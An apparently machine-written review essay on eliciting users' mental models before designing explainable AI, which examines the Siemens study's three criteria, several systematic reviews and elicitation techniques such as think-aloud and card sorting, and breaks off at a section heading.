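# Eliciting mental models before designing explainable AI: what the studies show

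## What a mental model is and what it means to elicit one before design

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand what an AI system does and why. Much of it consists of post-hoc methods, which take a finished model and produce something a person can inspect, such as a ranking of the inputs that most influenced a prediction or a similar case that would have received a different prediction. Other researchers prefer models simple enough to read directly. According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a central idea in this literature is that explanations help users form a "mental model" of how a system operates, which lets them anticipate its behaviour and judge its outputs. The paper also cautions that explanations can make people more confident in their judgments without making those judgments more accurate.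 *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2021) draws on mental model research to define the word "explainable".

Some researchers propose bringing in the mental model much earlier. A team would first find out what the intended users think and what they need explained, write that down, and only then design the system. In *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) looked on behalf of Siemens for earlier work of this kind and found nothing comparable to their own method. Whether they were right depends a good deal on how we define "mental model", "eliciting" and "before".

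### Where the idea comes from

*Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the idea of a mental model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds "small-scale models" of reality and runs them faster than real time, so the results can guide decisions. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of cranks and geared shafts that forecasts tides but looks nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

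More than 25 years later, Philip Johnson-Laird and others independently developed a theory of mental models to explain how people understand what they hear and read. In this version, a model's structure matters, and its parts correspond as far as possible to the parts of the situation. People reason by building models of the premises and looking for a conclusion that holds in all of them. Suppose that no beekeeper is an artist and no beekeeper is a chemist. These premises fit a model in which no artists are chemists and also one in which some are. No definite conclusion about artists and chemists holds in both models, so people tend to answer that nothing follows.

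Researchers in human-computer interaction borrowed the term and narrowed it. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (Carroll and Olson, 1987) reports on a US National Research Council workshop about what software users know. It defines a mental model as the user's understanding of what a system contains, how it works and why it works that way, in enough detail to try out an action mentally before taking it. The definition excludes two simpler kinds of knowledge. One is a memorised sequence, such as the nearly meaningless string that many users of one 1980s operating system typed to print a file. The other is a repertoire of methods, such as knowing three ways to find a passage in a manuscript and when each is quickest. People get plenty of routine work done with these kinds of knowledge, though neither includes any theory of how the software works.

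Where users do have such a theory, it is often wrong. In one experiment described in the 1987 report, students who had used calculators for years predicted what a series of key presses would do, and they disagreed even about when the machine performs the calculation. Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, watched experienced people press the clear button several times on calculators that did not need clearing. He concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, and that people mix up the rules of similar devices. These errors are useful to people designing explanations because they show where a user will misread the system.

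### Three things that share the name

The 1987 report already described confusion over the term "mental model", because researchers differed over whose model they meant and whether it was a model of the task, the interface or the inner workings. Usage has not become much more consistent since. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, note that researchers use the term interchangeably with related ones such as "folk theories" and "sensemaking", and *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of 88 studies, likewise found its use fragmented. In XAI the term refers to at least three different things, which a factory example helps to distinguish.

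A camera photographs printed circuit boards as they pass on a conveyor belt, and an image classifier flags the defective ones. A data scientist looks after the classifier. Its F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that combines two things: how many of the flagged boards really are defective, and how many of the defective boards it flags. Every Monday between 6 and 9 in the morning, the F1 score drops. (The Monday pattern comes from one of the data scientists whom Degen and colleagues interviewed; the rest of the story is invented around it.)

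**The mental model of the system** is what the data scientist believes about this classifier. She may believe that it was trained on pictures taken under steady light, that the lamps are dim when the line starts up after a weekend, and that the classifier labels shadows as scratches. Someone with access to the system can check whether each belief is true.

**The mental model of the task** is how she reasons about the job, with or without an AI system to help her. When she sees the drop, she might first ask whether it is real or noise from a small number of boards, and then whether other stations show it too. Next she might check whether the belt speed, lighting, material, software or incoming data has changed. Finally, she might weigh a repair against retraining the classifier, considering how long each would stop the line. An account of this reasoning is faithful if it matches what she actually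 does, whether or not her way of working is good.

Degen and colleagues at Siemens use the term **mental model for explanations** for a diagram of the content that people in one role need alongside the system's output for one task. Their diagram for maintaining a machine-learning model has boxes for the reported symptom with its place and time, the possible causes in ranked order, the evidence behind each possible response, and the causal chain that connects them. Filled in for the factory, it would hold the F1 curve for Monday morning, a note that the lighting had changed, "dim lamps" at the top of the list of causes with a confidence level, and the cost of doing nothing. The diagram doesn't record what anybody believes about the classifier, so although it can leave out something important or include so much that nobody reads it, it can't be mistaken as a belief can.

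Degen and colleagues use "mental model" in two senses within a few lines. They start with the psychologists' definition, an internal representation of external reality, then say that in explainability a mental model should contain explanation content suited to a role, a task and a goal. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* distinguishes a descriptive model, which is a researcher's approximation of what the user does know, from a prescriptive model, which is a designer's account of what the user should know. The Siemens diagram is closer to the prescriptive kind, even though users help to correct it, and it may well be more useful to a designer than a descriptive model. But a study showing that people hold wrong beliefs about a system isn't evidence of how good such a diagram is, and we can't infer users' beliefs from the fact that they like it.

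### What an explanation need consists of

The diagram rests on the idea that a particular person needs a particular thing explained. The most careful attempt to pin this down comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system has to do and be. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019), in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, observed that people who demand explainability often leave it unclear what they are demanding. Their remedy was a sentence with five blanks, which Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, quote in full. Whoever writes the requirement must name the system, the target group, the context, the thing to be explained (the "explanandum") and the aspect of that thing which matters. For the factory:

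| Blank | Entry |
|---|---|
| System (S) | The classifier and the software that monitors it |
| Target group (G) | Data scientists who maintain models already in operation |
| Context (C) | Monday, 6:40 a.m., the line is running, and someone must decide whether to repair, retrain or wait |
| Thing explained (X) | The drop in the F1 score |
| Aspect (Y) | Its cause |

Changing one entry changes the need. An operator at the belt wants to know whether to believe the classifier about the boards it is rejecting right now, and may not care why the score fell. The same data scientist on a quiet Wednesday has time to go through the raw images. A statement like "users need to understand the model" is too vague to fill in even two entries.

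Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare this scheme with later ones. In Köhl and colleagues' version, information E counts as an explanation of X if processing it in context C makes any representative of group G understand X with respect to Y. If G is data scientists, one qualified data scientist who still doesn't understand is enough to disqualify E. Leue and colleagues require only that the information contribute to understanding, and they add a goal that the explanation should serve. They also point out that only Köhl's scheme has a separate blank for the aspect, since other authors use "aspect" and "explanandum" interchangeably.

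The Monday drop is a decent reason to keep the two separate. A chart that establishes the cause of the drop may not show its cost or how long it is likely to last.

The scheme has no blank for the task, so the task has to go under context. This is a slight weakness, because what a user needs explained depends largely on the task. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, cites experiments in which the learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation. An explanation need is therefore something that a particular user needs explained in order to do a particular task.

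*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) also says that a system is explainable to a group only if something or someone can produce the explanation, whether the system itself, another system or a human expert. If nobody at the factory records how bright the lamps are, the explanation "the lamps were dim" may be correct but unavailable.

### Eliciting, validating and revising

Eliciting a mental model or a need means drawing it out in a form that other people can examine, for instance through an interview, a drawing or a prediction task. The resulting record is always indirect because, as Carroll and Olson explain, nobody can observe mental events directly, so researchers have to infer them from what people do and say. Norman writes the system as t, the user's mental model of it as M(t), and the researcher's conceptualisation of that mental model as C(M(t)), which he calls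 "a model of a model".

Validation means checking the record with people other than those who drafted it, and the checks can differ greatly. To measure agreement, a team could show the factory diagram to other data scientists and ask what is missing. To measure how well the diagram fits practice, the team could watch them handle a real drop and compare what they look at with what the boxes contain. To measure whether explanations built from the diagram help, it could count how often people use them to find the true cause. A diagram could easily pass one check and fail another, so "validated" means little unless the researchers state what they measured.

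Revision means changing the record based on the results of the check. The participants in all of this should be representative users, people from the group that will work with the system. Designers and developers know things that those users don't, and a colleague who stands in for a user has to guess.

### "Before", and the three Siemens criteria

"Before design" can refer to at least three moments.

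Before the AI model exists, the team can still decide nearly everything. If data scientists ask for lighting conditions in their explanations, the team can put a light sensor on the station and choose a type of model that uses its readings. Before anyone designs the explanation interface, the model may already be finished, and the team can then choose freely only among things that the model and its logs can provide. Before implementation, the team may already have detailed screen designs, but it can still move or add a box at a user's request without rewriting code. These stages can come in a different order, since a team may sketch screens long before it trains a model.

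Eliciting mental models "before design" can mean before the AI model is built or before its explanation interface is final, and a hospital project in Norway shows why the difference matters. Sporsem and colleagues followed a team building a system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy from videos. The researchers had completed and tested the prediction model before they began working on explanations for it. Their later work with clinicians therefore came after the model was built but before the explanation interface was final.

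Degen and colleagues judged earlier studies by three criteria. A study should "use mental models to capture uncertainty addressing explanations" (C1), "demonstrate how to elicit, validate, and improve mental models with target user group representatives" (C2), and "create and validate mental models before system design or implementation" (C3). By "uncertainty addressing explanations" they mean content that users receive in addition to the system's output, because the output may be wrong.

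The exact wording of the criteria affects which studies pass. C1 requires explanation content, so even a careful study of what users believe about a system fails it. C2 has three requirements, and a study must meet all of them. The Siemens group marked down its own previous studies on C2 solely because they had not improved the model after users gave feedback. "Demonstrate how" adds a reporting requirement, so researchers who did everything right but described it in one sentence would also fail. The "or" in C3 leaves the timing loose, so on a generous reading, a study passes if it comes after the design is complete but before programming starts.

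### Why ask early, and whether it is possible

The usual practical argument for early elicitation is that changing a design on paper costs less than changing a finished system. Degen and colleagues make a version of this argument when they write that mental models help people design for explanation before "cost-intensive research and development begins". They also expect early elicitation to keep designers from considering only the explanations that existing technology offers. Both points are plausible, but the paper reports no measurement for either, such as a comparison between projects that elicited mental models early and projects that did so late.

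Better evidence supports a related complaint, that XAI researchers tend to build first and settle the purpose afterwards. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed new methods, only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve, and only 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. They left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 53% had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 44% reported difficulty explaining the results to end users.

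Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the objection that deep learning also had working methods long before it had a theory. They argue that predictive accuracy gave deep learning a clear signal of progress, and that XAI has no similar signal. This is a good reason to decide early whom an explanation is for and what it should do, but it does not show that a team has to elicit mental models to do so. A clear written requirement might work as well.

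The first serious objection to eliciting mental models before design is that nobody can have a mental model of a system that does not exist. Norman says people form mental models by interacting with the target system and keep changing them as they use it. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, likewise say that users of AI typically build their mental models from what they observe during use. The Siemens case is open to this objection because the researchers asked data scientists about a system the researchers themselves call "futuristic", which would generate, deploy and maintain machine-learning models with little human help.

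The objection largely holds for the mental model of the system. People do have expectations about machines they have never used, and Sanchez and colleagues count prior knowledge and expectations among the things that shape a mental model. A designer may want to know about these expectations, but they come from other machines, and people may abandon them within the first week of real use.

The other two things called mental models are easier to elicit before design. Data scientists were tracking down drops in accuracy before anyone proposed automating the job, so researchers can elicit their reasoning about the task. Data scientists can also say what they would want to see before acting on a machine's advice. Human factors researchers have long faced the same difficulty, which they call the "envisioned world problem". Miller and Feigh (2019), in *Addressing the envisioned world problem*, describe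 it as building technology for work that does not yet exist. They applied cognitive work analysis, a framework for studying what a job demands of the people who do it, to a decision aid for human spaceflight operations. Elix and Naikar, in *Designing safe and effective future systems*, acknowledge that systems that do not yet exist pose special challenges for such an analysis, but they see growing evidence that it can handle them.

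The reply is still incomplete, because a new system changes the task. Once software at the factory ranks the likely causes of a Monday drop, the data scientist spends the morning deciding whether to believe the ranking instead of looking for the cause. Nobody has done that job with that software before, so when she says beforehand what explanations she will want, she is partly predicting her own needs. Sporsem and colleagues concluded from the hospital project that repeated prototyping and observation are the best way to discover requirements of this kind, which meant the clinicians needed something to try.

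## What the literature reviews checked and found

In a short passage of their 2025 paper, Degen and colleagues considered whether anyone had already elicited mental models before design, and with the right people. They compared eight earlier works with their three criteria and concluded that none used a comparable technique. Other researchers have reviewed much larger bodies of work on mental models, explanation interfaces and user studies in XAI, but their reviews don't settle the question, mostly because they were investigating something else.

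### Eight works against three criteria

The three criteria concern the content of the mental model (C1), the work done with target users (C2) and the timing (C3).

Four of the eight works deal with ways of drawing out a mental model. In *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), an expert talked through a system's behaviour while watching videos of it. *Measuring perceived trust in XAI-assisted decision-making by eliciting a mental model* (Abbaspour Onari, Grau and colleagues, 2023) represented medical experts' thinking as a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts joined by weighted links. *Exploring mental models for explainable artificial intelligence* (Sheridan, Murphy and O'Sullivan, 2023) used design thinking workshops. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) gave an overview of methods, including the diagramming task that the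 Siemens group adopted.

Two more works are conceptual. One is the paper in which Merry, Riddle and Warren define explainability. The other is *Considerations on explainable AI and users' mental models*, a 2019 workshop paper by Rutjes, Willemsen and IJsselsteijn. The last two come from Siemens itself: Degen, Budnik and colleagues (2023) wrote *How To Explain It To a Model Manager?*, and Degen and Budnik (2024) wrote *How to Explain it to System Testers?*

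In the table, "not stated" marks a cell for which Degen and colleagues give no verdict.

| Work | C1: explanation content | C2: elicit, validate and improve with target users | C3: before design or implementation | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues (2023) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) | Not stated | Not stated | Not met | The expert needs to see the system behaving |
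| Merry and colleagues (2021) | Not stated | Not met | Not stated | No description of how to elicit or validate |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues (2023) | Not met | Not stated | Not stated | The maps predict trust but don't identify the explanation content people need |
| Rutjes and colleagues (2019) | Not stated | Not met | Not stated | No detail on elicitation or validation |
| Sheridan and colleagues (2023) | Not stated | Not met | Not stated | No representatives of the target user group |
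| Siemens, model managers (2023) | Met | Both "met" and "not met" | Not stated | No improvement of the model after user feedback |
| Siemens, system testers (2024) | Met | Both "met" and "not met" | Not stated | No improvement of the model after user feedback |

Degen and colleagues give a verdict for nine of the 24 cells. Most of the others don't need one, because failing any of the three criteria rules a work out. The exception is Hoffman and colleagues' overview, which has no verdict at all. Readers have to guess that an overview of methods doesn't count as a study that uses one.

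Column C3, which covers whether elicitation came before design, has the fewest verdicts. Only one of the eight works has a verdict, and the check did not settle the question for the other seven, including the two from Siemens.

The one verdict in that column is also debatable. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues' method as published may well have come too late for C3, but a team could use the technique earlier. The expert needs something to watch, but it doesn't have to be the finished system. Before building anything, a team could film a simulation or a person secretly playing the part of the machine.

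The three outside studies that elicited someone's mental model each fail a different criterion: Chiyah Garcia and colleagues on timing, Abbaspour Onari and colleagues on content, and Sheridan and colleagues on participants. Because the table has blank cells, it doesn't show that each study met the other two criteria, or that all the pieces already existed and only needed to be combined.

### Two arguments for mental models that come without a method

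Merry et al. and Rutjes et al. both argue that mental models matter, but neither paper describes how to elicit them, so both papers fail C2.

Merry, Riddle and Warren proposed a new definition of explainable AI. As Degen and colleagues summarize it, the definition uses team members' mental models to align the AI system's explanations, and an effective explanation needs an "audience, language, and purpose". At the factory, an explanation of the dim lamps would vary with all three. An explanation for the operator at the belt should be in terms of boards and lamps, and should help the operator decide whether to check the rejected boards by hand. One for the data scientist can include F1 curves and confidence levels, and should help the data scientist choose between repairing the lamps and retraining the classifier.

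Audience corresponds to the target group in the fill-in sentence by Köhl and colleagues, and purpose corresponds to the goal that Leue and colleagues later added. Köhl's sentence has no blank for language, although an explanation in the wrong vocabulary can fail even when its content is right.

With a definition like this, a designer knows what to find out but not how. Somebody at the factory would still have to decide which data scientists to study, whether to interview them or watch them work, how to record the findings, and who should check the result. C2 covers these decisions.

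Rutjes, Willemsen and IJsselsteijn argue that explanations have to take account of the user's mental model. For example, the operator might believe that the classifier compares every board with a stored photograph of a perfect one. If she gets an accurate message that dim lamps are causing false alarms, she may conclude that someone should take a new photograph under dim light, which would fix nothing. A designer who knew about her belief might have added that the classifier learned from thousands of pictures taken under bright light. But the designer must first elicit that belief, and Degen and colleagues found no account of how to do so in Rutjes and colleagues' paper.

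In Rutjes and colleagues' paper, the operator's belief concerns only the classifier, whereas Degen and colleagues want a model that also covers outcomes, inputs and context of use. Because of this further mismatch, which the C2 verdict does not reflect, even a complete, well-tested procedure for eliciting such beliefs could fail C1.

Two of the papers are conceptual and, as expected, contain no procedure. Their failure on C2 isn't evidence that anyone had tried early elicitation and found it hard. If we set them aside, and also exclude the methods overview and the group's own earlier work, the check compares the Siemens method with three studies.

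### How much the check can support

Degen and colleagues say they reviewed "XAI and mental model literature" and list the criteria they used. They don't name a database or give search terms, a date range or the number of papers rejected, so a reader can't repeat the search or estimate what it missed.

*Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) prints the search string used in three databases, so readers can dispute it, and accounts for all 7,084 results. Removing duplicates left 6,095. The team rejected 1,023 of these for failing the quality criteria and another 4,658 based on their titles and abstracts. They read the remaining 414 in full and kept 142, then added four that they found by following citations. Three researchers did the filtering independently, and their agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would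 produce.

It would be unfair to expect all this of a related-work section, which is meant to place a new study among related ones. Few user studies begin with a full systematic review. But conclusions drawn from such a section have to be modest, especially when they rest on only eight works.

A sample of eight studies is too small for a count of zero to show much. If one in every twenty relevant studies met all three criteria, a random sample of eight would still contain none of them about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). In a random sample of 88, the chance of finding none would be about 1%.

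Degen and colleagues selected their eight deliberately, presumably as the closest matches they knew. A zero among the closest matches is more informative than a zero among random ones, so how much this zero tells us depends on whether they knew the closest matches.

There is reason to doubt the Siemens check's finding. Its 57 references don't include *Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a staged process for designing explanations around users' mental models. The check also leaves out several projects in which researchers consulted users before settling on an explanation, all described in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022. One team, working on a tool that predicts university admissions, held a workshop with prospective students, current graduate students, faculty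 members, algorithm experts and interface designers. Another asked what explanations people needed from a COVID-19 symptom checker. A third ran a pilot study with six clinicians to learn which functions and explanation methods they expected from a decision aid.

The same survey describes a question bank by Liao and colleagues of more than 50 questions that users might ask about an AI system, in nine categories such as "why", "why not" and "what if". In a later paper, Liao and colleagues turned it into a design method in which designers find out through user research which questions people have, choose explanation techniques that answer them, and refine the interface in rounds. Degen and colleagues relate their own standard questions to the question bank in their discussion, but they don't assess it against C1, C2 and C3.

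Vocabulary may explain part of this. C1 requires that a study "use mental models", and most of the projects in Ma's survey set out to find users' needs instead. Yet a list of the explanations that six clinicians expect is much more like the Siemens diagram than a fuzzy cognitive map is. If studies qualify only when they use the term "mental model", the check will exclude closely related studies and include less related ones. It is still unclear whether any of these projects would meet all three criteria, since asking six clinicians what they expect is elicitation but not validation or revision.

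Degen and colleagues' assessment of their own earlier studies is the clearest sign that the criteria need work. They write in a single sentence that the 2023 and 2024 studies both meet and do not meet C2. Both statements make sense if the first refers to eliciting a model and checking it with users, and the second to the missing revision.

Even this split doesn't fully resolve the difficulty, because the researchers say in their discussion that those earlier studies used "no validation of the initial mental model". The most likely explanation is that users saw the model only in a final round, after the team had made screen mock-ups from it. That would be a sort of validation, but a late one, and separate columns for eliciting, validating and improving would have shown this.

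The 2025 study states that "none of the discussed work uses a comparable technique". This supports the claim that, in its authors' reading, none of the eight works discussed documents the whole sequence of drafting a model of explanation content, checking it with target users and revising it before design. Even this claim depends on a generous reading of "comparable", because the full sentence mentions eliciting and validating but not improving or timing. The study also reports that the two earlier Siemens studies did elicit mental models for explanations, so they differ from the 2025 study only in lacking the revision step.

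The sentence doesn't show that no such study existed in early 2025. Degen and colleagues come close to claiming this in their discussion, where they call the whole approach "novel" in the context of XAI. They may be right, since their method combines a particular kind of content, a particular kind of participant, three separate steps and an early date, and it is fairly easy to be first with a combination that specific. But such a narrow claim tells us less than a broader one would about how XAI researchers usually work.

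### What the larger reviews recorded

In a systematic review, researchers set their search and selection rules, then record the same facts about every study they select, which is called coding. A review can count only what the reviewers coded. The question here is whether any of them coded three facts: when a study's researchers elicited the mental model or need, whether the participants belonged to the group that would use the system, and whether the researchers later revised their record of that model or need.

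*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, the largest review of mental model elicitation, covers 88 empirical studies. It records how each study defines and elicits mental models and what type of mental model the method assumes, then analyses how these vary across types of AI system. Its summary doesn't list timing, representative users or revision among the variables.

They found that researchers elicit mental models either to evaluate a specific system or to bring out lay theories about a whole class of systems. Neither purpose matches that of the Siemens group. An evaluation needs a system to evaluate. A study of lay theories can come before any particular product, but it identifies beliefs about a kind of machine, and a designer would still have to work out what to explain.

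Sanchez and colleagues give the example of programmers who may assume that an AI coding agent can't read files listed in a .gitignore file, which tells version control software what to leave out. If the programmers are wrong, they may send sensitive data to an outside company. A designer who knew about this false belief might add a warning, but would still have to find out what else a programmer needs to see before accepting the agent's work.

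*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* finds that researchers' choice of method depends more on the type of system and the habits of their research community than on theory, particularly in work on predictive and explainable AI and on self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles. If XAI researchers mostly elicit mental models the way their colleagues do, other methods may be rare because of custom rather than difficulty. The review ends with nine guidelines meant to make the choice more deliberate.

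The results of such studies are difficult to compare. Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four families: asking questions, as in interviews; letting participants talk, as when they think aloud or teach the researcher how the system works; setting structured tests, such as asking what the system will do next; and having people make something, such as a drawing or a set of sorted cards. Each family rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so a drawing and a set of predictions from the same person could conflict without either being a mistake.

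The same group, which is organising a workshop for 2027, also asks what elicitation contributes to interface design and whether designers could get the same insights by other means. The group knows this literature well and still lists this as an open question, yet the case for eliciting mental models before design depends on elicitation giving designers insights they could not get otherwise.

Cena and Grasso (2025), in *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents*, review work on chatbots and voice assistants only. They start from a problem with the use of existing agents, the frustration people feel when an agent falls short of their expectations. Their findings could still inform the design of new agents.

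Reviews of XAI itself focus more on who took part in the studies. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems*, searched two databases for studies from 2016 to 2023 and got 452 results. They kept 116 after reading the abstracts and 65 after reading the full texts. Of these 65 studies, 31 had only lay users as participants, 18 had only domain experts and 13 had both.

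These categories don't quite match what C2 asks about. A domain expert knows the field but may not be a representative user, meaning someone who will use the system. For example, an experienced radiologist might try out a tool meant for family doctors. Mangold and colleagues also count video game players as domain experts when the system is a game, which is sensible for their purposes but shows how much the label depends on the setting. Lay participants may not be representative users either, since a person recruited to judge an explanation of a loan decision may never have applied for a loan.

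Cappuccio and colleagues coded 13 facts about each of their 146 papers, including the type of user, by which they mean the system's target audience. This again differs from who took part in the study. By their count, 48 papers cover systems for domain experts, 38 for non-experts and 22 for AI experts, while 21 don't specify an audience. They also note that researchers often recruited participants online through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers can therefore state a clear target audience but test their interface on other people.

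Cappuccio and colleagues found 22 papers aimed at AI experts, while Mangold and colleagues found no study with such users. The difference must come partly from definitions. Mangold and colleagues reserve "AI expert" for people who design machine-learning algorithms and methods of interpretation, and they call people who use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research "data experts". Only nine of the 65 studies they reviewed included data experts. The data scientists in the Siemens study, who train, test and maintain models, fall somewhere between these two groups. Mangold and colleagues' sample therefore gives more support to Degen and colleagues' claim that research on this role's explanation needs is limited than to their claim that their method is new.

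Neither team coded the timing of elicitation. Cappuccio and colleagues recorded the type of study, but only for evaluations of the finished interface: 53 controlled experiments, 28 interviews, 18 user observations, 15 usability studies and smaller numbers of other kinds. The 28 interviews don't count as early elicitation, because they were held to find out whether people liked the result rather than what they needed.

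Mangold and colleagues went further and excluded early work by rule. When a paper described several rounds of testing, they coded only the final evaluation. If a team interviewed nurses for a month, changed its design twice on their advice and then ran an experiment, only the experiment would appear in the data. The researchers also dropped any concept that occurred in fewer than five papers, so even if they had coded early elicitation, they would have left it out of the results unless at least five papers included it.

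The rule suits a review of evaluation methods, but Mangold and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. They note that their design goals don't necessarily match needs gathered from users, and that a lack of early user involvement may have favoured goals that matter more to developers than to users. They recommend identifying the user group after analysing human requirements and before development, but they didn't measure how often such early work happens.

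They record mental models as a measure of success. In their scheme, a mental model is what users understand about how the system works, and a typical study asks participants to explain the algorithm in their own words after seeing it. Cappuccio and colleagues come closer to treating mental models as a starting point. Summarising the guidelines they collected, they advise designers to accommodate users' mental models, and add that solutions that seem effective to developers are often not ideal for end users. However, this advice doesn't show how many teams found out what those mental models were.

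Ma draws the distinction that comes closest to C3, since it concerns the order in which researchers work. In some studies, researchers start from a research question. They choose, say, two types of explanation, build a prototype for a simulated task with a public dataset, and recruit people for an experiment. In others, they start from users' needs. They interview people or design with them, build the explanation interface on what they learn, and then evaluate it. Ma calls the needs-driven kind rare by comparison but gives no number. This describes the field as of May 2022, and Ma notes that many empirical studies have appeared since.

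| Review | Material | Timing of elicitation | Representative users | Revision of the recorded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* | 88 studies that elicit mental models of AI systems | Not among the variables listed | Not among the variables listed | Not among the variables listed |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | 146 papers on explanation interfaces | Not coded | Partly: the system's target audience | Not coded |
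| Mangold and colleagues | 65 user studies of XAI systems | Not coded; final evaluations only | Partly: the participants' expertise | Not coded |
| Ma | Empirical XAI studies up to May 2022 | Partly: calls studies that start from users' needs rare, without a count | Discusses types of user | No count |

### Why early studies slip through

The rules for selecting studies already filter out much early work, so adding columns to these coding sheets would not have been enough. The Siemens study is a good test because it raised the question, and a review able to answer that question should at least be able to find it.

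Cappuccio and colleagues accepted a paper only if it included an explanation algorithm and a user study as part of its evaluation. They allowed systems that don't fully exist, such as those in "Wizard of Oz" studies, where a person secretly plays the part of the AI. The Siemens group's study would still be excluded, because it showed participants diagrams and mock-ups of a future system with no algorithm to generate explanations. Any study that stops at elicitation would be excluded too. The rule is therefore most likely to exclude elicitation that is done early in a project and published separately.

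Mangold and colleagues excluded papers that did not evaluate an XAI system. They also searched only for papers that combined a term such as "usability testing" or "user feedback" with one such as "cognitive load", "trust" or "engagement", which are terms people use when testing a product. The Siemens paper appeared too late for their search, but they would probably have left out an identical paper from 2022.

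*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* required studies to elicit people's mental models of AI systems. A diagram of what a data scientist needs to see, including conveyor speed and lighting conditions, arguably isn't such a model, so strict reviewers would have good reason to exclude it.

We can't tell from older reviews how often teams consult users before designing an explanation either, because those reviews counted evaluations, which come afterward. Mangold and colleagues cite one review in which only a fifth of XAI papers included any evaluation with users, and another in which 41% of 62 studies lacked one. A low rate of evaluation doesn't mean that early consultation is rarer still. A company might interview its staff carefully before a project and never publish a test of the result, while a university lab might run an excellent experiment on an explanation it designed without asking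 anyone.

Nobody has yet measured at scale how often researchers elicit a mental model from representative users before design, or how often they then revise it. Ma's "rare" is an informed impression, and Degen and colleagues' "none" covers eight works. Both are consistent with early elicitation hardly ever happening, but almost as consistent with it happening fairly regularly under other names, such as requirements analysis or co-design, and in papers outside the reviews' scope.

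## Studies of elicitation methods

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists eleven methods for finding out what users think, ranging from interviews to a task in which people look for mistakes in an explanation. (The same group wrote the 2023 overview that the Siemens researchers cite.) Tests of these methods are much scarcer. A useful test would establish whether two methods give similar results for the same person, whether those results predict how well the person does a job, or how much of what the person knows or needs a method misses.

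### What each family asks of people

Suppose the factory plans to buy software that ranks the likely causes of a drop in the F1 score. The data scientist who looks after the classifier could help the software's designers through any of the four families of technique that Sanchez and colleagues distinguish.

In an interview, a researcher might ask a participant what she looked at first when making a recent decision. This assumes that she remembers and can put it into words, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the interviewer's skill. Cognitive task analysis is a more demanding version in which an expert goes through the same decision several times, in finer detail each time. Block and Ragan (2020), who reviewed ways of measuring how people understand data systems, describe it in *Micro-entries* as hard to conduct but potentially valuable.

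In other techniques, the participant does more of the talking. In the think-aloud method, participants voice their thoughts while they work. In the original procedure, by the psychologists Ericsson and Simon, the researcher demonstrates with an example and then stays quiet, except for a simple reminder if the participant falls silent for too long. Many researchers now interrupt with questions, which gets them the information they want but may disturb the thinking they are studying. In teach-back, the participant explains how something works to a real or imaginary learner.

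Structured tests produce numbers more easily. In a prediction test, people see a situation and predict what the system will do. In a matching test, they choose which of several explanations or diagrams comes closest to what they believe. In one experiment that Block and Ragan describe, physics students picked the problem they would solve in the way most similar to a given one, and their choices showed whether they had noticed the underlying principle or only the surface details. With rating scales, people rate how well they understand.

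Finally, people can draw diagrams or sort cards. The data scientist could draw the causes of a drop as boxes and arrows, or sort cards marked "lamp", "shadow", "belt speed" and "scratch" into piles. A diagram can show that someone thinks one thing causes another, whereas a card sort shows only that they think the two belong together. Diagrams take longer, and Block and Ragan note that formal mapping techniques need instruction and practice.

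| Technique | What the researcher has to assume | Can it come before the system exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview or open question | People remember what they did and can describe it | Yes, for the present job and for explanation needs |
| Think-aloud | Talking doesn't disturb the thinking | Yes, for the present job; otherwise it needs a mock-up or simulation |
| Teach-back | A good explanation comes from a good understanding | Only for a job or a system that people already know |
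| Prediction test | Correct predictions come from correct beliefs | Only with a mock-up or simulation |
| Rating scale | People are good judges of their own understanding | Only for expectations |
| Drawing or diagramming | Boxes and arrows resemble the way people think | Yes, for the present job and for explanation needs |
| Card sorting | Similarity between terms reflects how people organise their knowledge | Yes, for the present job |

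Early timing (C3) therefore rules out few techniques, mostly tests of what people believe about a particular finished system. A technique that can be used early may still fail on explanation content (C1). Card sorting, for example, won't reveal that the data scientist wants to see what would be lost by doing nothing.

### What people can't tell a researcher

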